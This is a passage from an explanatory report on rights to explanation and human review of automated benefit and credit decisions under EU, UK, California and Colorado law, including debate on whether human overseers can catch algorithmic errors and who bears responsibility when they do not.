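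The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled part of this. In the first case, a bank refused a woman a loan after seeing her credit score from SCHUFA, a German agency. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have owed her an explanation it could not give, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score even though it could.

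The SCHUFA test depends on how much someone relied on the score, not on who signed the letter. But the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the Court did not define how strong the reliance has to be, so it is unclear how the test applies to a council officer who follows their own council's system.

In the second case, a phone company turned a customer down because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, states that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but need not disclose the algorithm. A complicated formula would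 not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

Companies often reply that their methods are trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the company then shows the disputed information privately to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. This also helps in checking whether the reasons the customer receives are the real ones, which she cannot tell herself. The Austrian court had asked how anyone could verify them, and the judgment, CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), lists verification among the subjects at its head.

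A faithful explanation can still leave out what the person most needs. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring as its example and criticises the focus on the algorithm because decisions are part of a wider social reality. The council's applicant may learn exactly how £1,900 led to a refusal, but her complaint is that the council should not count her mother's money.

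### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act addresses decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. It classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including assessing who qualifies for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

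Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions based on the system's output even if an official made them.

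Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the oversight duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

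The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole AI Act, not just the oversight duties. So it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, and someone refused a benefit in an EU country in December 2026 should rely mainly on the GDPR.

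### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Significant decisions made by machine alone used to be banned with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed them, subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data (Slaughter and May, *New ICO guidance on ADM*), which could matter to the council because bank statements can show payments to a church, a trade union or a clinic.

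In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance for the new rules until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

Businesses must comply with California's rules from 1 January 2027, according to the state privacy agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (CPPA, 2025). The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and hiring, but not public benefits. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that people can ask what output the system produced about them and how the business used it. With some exceptions, the business must also let them opt out in advance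 or appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn the decision.

None of this applies if a human was involved in the decision. In California, that means a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" does not meet the second requirement.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January as the start date.

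The Colorado law covers public benefits as well as private services, and applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" a decision. Within 30 days of a refusal, the deployer must send the person a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it, even if the person hasn't requested one. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have training and authority, and not default to the system's output.

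Much still depends on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the draft rules published in August. Deployers would have to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a vague reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. Reviewers could not use automated decision-making technology in the review, and would have to be protected from pressure by managers.

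The August draft also offered two tests of whether a system had more than a trivial influence. The first depends on whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding, and whether he saw the primary evidence or only the output. Researchers measure reliance in a similar way. The second test gives more weight to whether he analysed other information and had the knowledge and authority to decide for himself. Byte Back expects deployers to escape the law more easily under the second test.

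Businesses objected to parts of a revised draft of the rules dated 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that the rules go beyond the statute and that companies need at least a year to comply. The attorney general's office has said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

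### What the refused applicant can ask for

The applicant lives in Britain, so she should write to the council, which is responsible for how it uses her data, not to the company that built the system. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, including the system's recommendation, the information it drew on and any note the officer made. The council must normally reply within a month and cannot usually charge her. She should also ask whether anyone read her bank statements before refusing her, because the answer determines which other rights she has.

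A useful reply would be: "The system recommended refusal because your account held more than £1,500. The officer approved this without adding a note." She could then send proof that most of the money is her mother's. A reply that the system "considers income, savings and household size" would not explain the decision in her case. It would also fall short of the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which British courts may consider but need not follow.

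She can also ask the council to correct its records. The £1,900 balance is accurate, but recording all of it as her savings is not. If the council does not answer properly, she can complain to it and then to the ICO. Organisations must have a procedure for such complaints from 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

The next table shows how much depends on the officer's signature. For California, it assumes that a private lender refused her a loan.

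| Law | If the system refused her alone | If an officer approved the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Information about the logic, and usually a human review | The same only if his part was a formality; otherwise a copy of her data |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, once the right is usable | The same |
| Britain | Information about the decision, a chance to contest it and human intervention | A copy of her data, but no special safeguards if he was meaningfully involved |
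| California | Details of the output and how the lender used it, and usually an opt-out or appeal | None of these if his involvement passes the three-part test |
| Colorado | A notice within 30 days, and human review on request | The same, unless the output had only a trivial influence |

In Britain and California, adding a human reviewer can therefore take rights away from the person affected by the decision. This makes sense if the reviewer reads the claimant's file, because she has then had the human judgement that the safeguards are meant to secure. If he doesn't, she has a right to those safeguards but will struggle to prove it. The best evidence would be how long he had her file open, whether he looked at the statements and how often he overrules the system. The council holds all of this evidence, and a request for her own data would reveal little about how he treats other claims.

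### How often people use these rights

Some duties apply automatically, such as the notice Colorado requires after a refusal. But people have to request the fuller explanations under Articles 15 and 86, details of the output in California, and human review in Colorado. There appear to be no published figures on how many people ask for an explanation of an automated decision, or how many of them get a useful one.

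The GDPR's rule on automated decisions had a predecessor in a 1995 directive, and *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) describes that earlier rule as a dead letter. This could mean that people did not know about the rule, that it covered too few decisions, or that nobody enforced it.

American health insurance offers a rough comparison. The research organisation KFF found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims. Insurers upheld 56% of the appealed refusals and reversed the rest. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often. An appeal also takes more effort than a request for reasons, and not all of these refusals involved AI. Still, the figures show that almost nobody may use a right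 even when it is worth using.

At the same rate, a council that refused 300 people, 20 of them wrongly, would get at most three requests. If the people wrongly refused were no more likely to ask than the rest, the council would have only about a one in five chance of hearing from any of them. The manager could not take the lack of requests as a sign that the system was working well.

Colorado's automatic notice should at least tell people that a system was involved in their refusal, but it may not show how many of them then request a review. From January 2028, the state's attorney general must report each year on enforcement cases and on how many companies got a chance to correct violations. The law does not require a count of the people who asked for a review or won one.

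Under the Colorado law, only the attorney general can sue a deployer for failing to send a notice or provide a review, though someone who never received a notice can complain to the attorney general. Until 2030, deployers generally get 60 days to correct a violation before they can be sued, unless it was deliberate or repeated.

### Whether a person can oversee the system

Rights to human review offer little protection if the reviewer agrees with whatever the system recommends. Ben Green made this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies that called for human oversight. Some banned fully automated decisions, some emphasized officials' discretion, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green argued that all of them rest on the assumption that people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes,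 and that the evidence does not support it.

He also concluded that such policies can make matters worse. A government that could not defend letting a flawed system refuse benefits may find it easier to defend a system that "only advises" an official. If the official cannot catch the system's errors, the policy makes the system look acceptable without making it safer. The policy also shifts blame from the people who bought the system to the person who has to use it.

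Experiments since 2022, such as Shaw and Nave's on wrong chatbot answers, have mostly strengthened the first part of Green's argument. Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but no experiment described so far shows that awareness alone prevents over-reliance.

The main reply is that people oversee badly when they work under bad conditions, which can be changed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer needs four things: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. If an officer's manager punishes him for overruling the system, he lacks that power in practice, even if his job description grants it. He lacks the relevant information if all he sees is the word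 "refuse".

There is some evidence from real work that overseers can catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Some of the scores were wrong because of a software fault. Staff were less likely to follow these scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

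The Allegheny workers had other information about the case, unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers in the chatbot experiment. But the study covers one office and one kind of fault. Although it shows that staff followed wrong scores less often, it does not show that they caught most of them.

Reviewers also need enough time, but none of the legal definitions of human review or involvement described above sets a minimum. Suppose a careful reading of a claim takes 20 minutes, so the officer can read 21 claims in a seven-hour day. If the council expects him to approve 60, he has seven minutes for each, and could have all the training and authority the law requires but too little time to use them.

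Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual. An agency would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review this evidence and reasoning before the agency went ahead. For the council, the evidence could come from a trial in which the manager added some recommendations she knew to be wrong and counted how many the officers caught. If they caught 12 of 20, the council could not honestly call their approval a reliable safeguard. Green and his critics could agree on this trial, since it would show whether better conditions had improved oversight.

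### Who answers for an approved decision

When an officer approves a wrong recommendation, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Andreas Matthias described one version of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A system that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen. Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible if no one had enough control over the system.

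Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them to take control in a confusing situation.

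Both problems can affect the same refusal. The supplier could not have foreseen this applicant's arrangement with her mother, and the manager never saw the claim, so neither seems at fault. The officer gets the blame because his name is on the letter, even though he had a queue to work through and only seven minutes for her claim.

Several philosophers think Matthias's gap is smaller than it looks. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people choose, not on how complex the technology is. The manager could not predict this particular error, but she knew the system would make some, and she can answer for her decision about how much time officers would get to find them.

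Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate four questions that the word "responsibility" tends to blur: who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to the person it affected, who answers to the public for it, and who has the duty to prevent the next mistake. An organisation can settle one of these and leave the others open. If the council paid the applicant her £600 and apologised, she might still not know why it had refused her, and the next person looking after a relative's money would get the same letter.

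The law works best at deciding who must pay compensation or give an explanation. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for what its chatbot told him, and nobody had to decide whether an employee was to blame. Article 86 makes the deployer responsible for explaining, and Colorado's law doesn't accept the use of an automated system as an excuse for breaking other laws. In discrimination cases, it also divides fault between the developer and the deployer and voids contract terms that would make one cover the other's share.

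These rules protect the applicant better than they protect the officer. They stop the council from blaming its software, but not from disciplining the officer for approving what the software recommended. Whether disciplining him would be fair depends on what he could see, how long he had, and what happened to him the last time he overruled the system. A council could record these facts for every claim.
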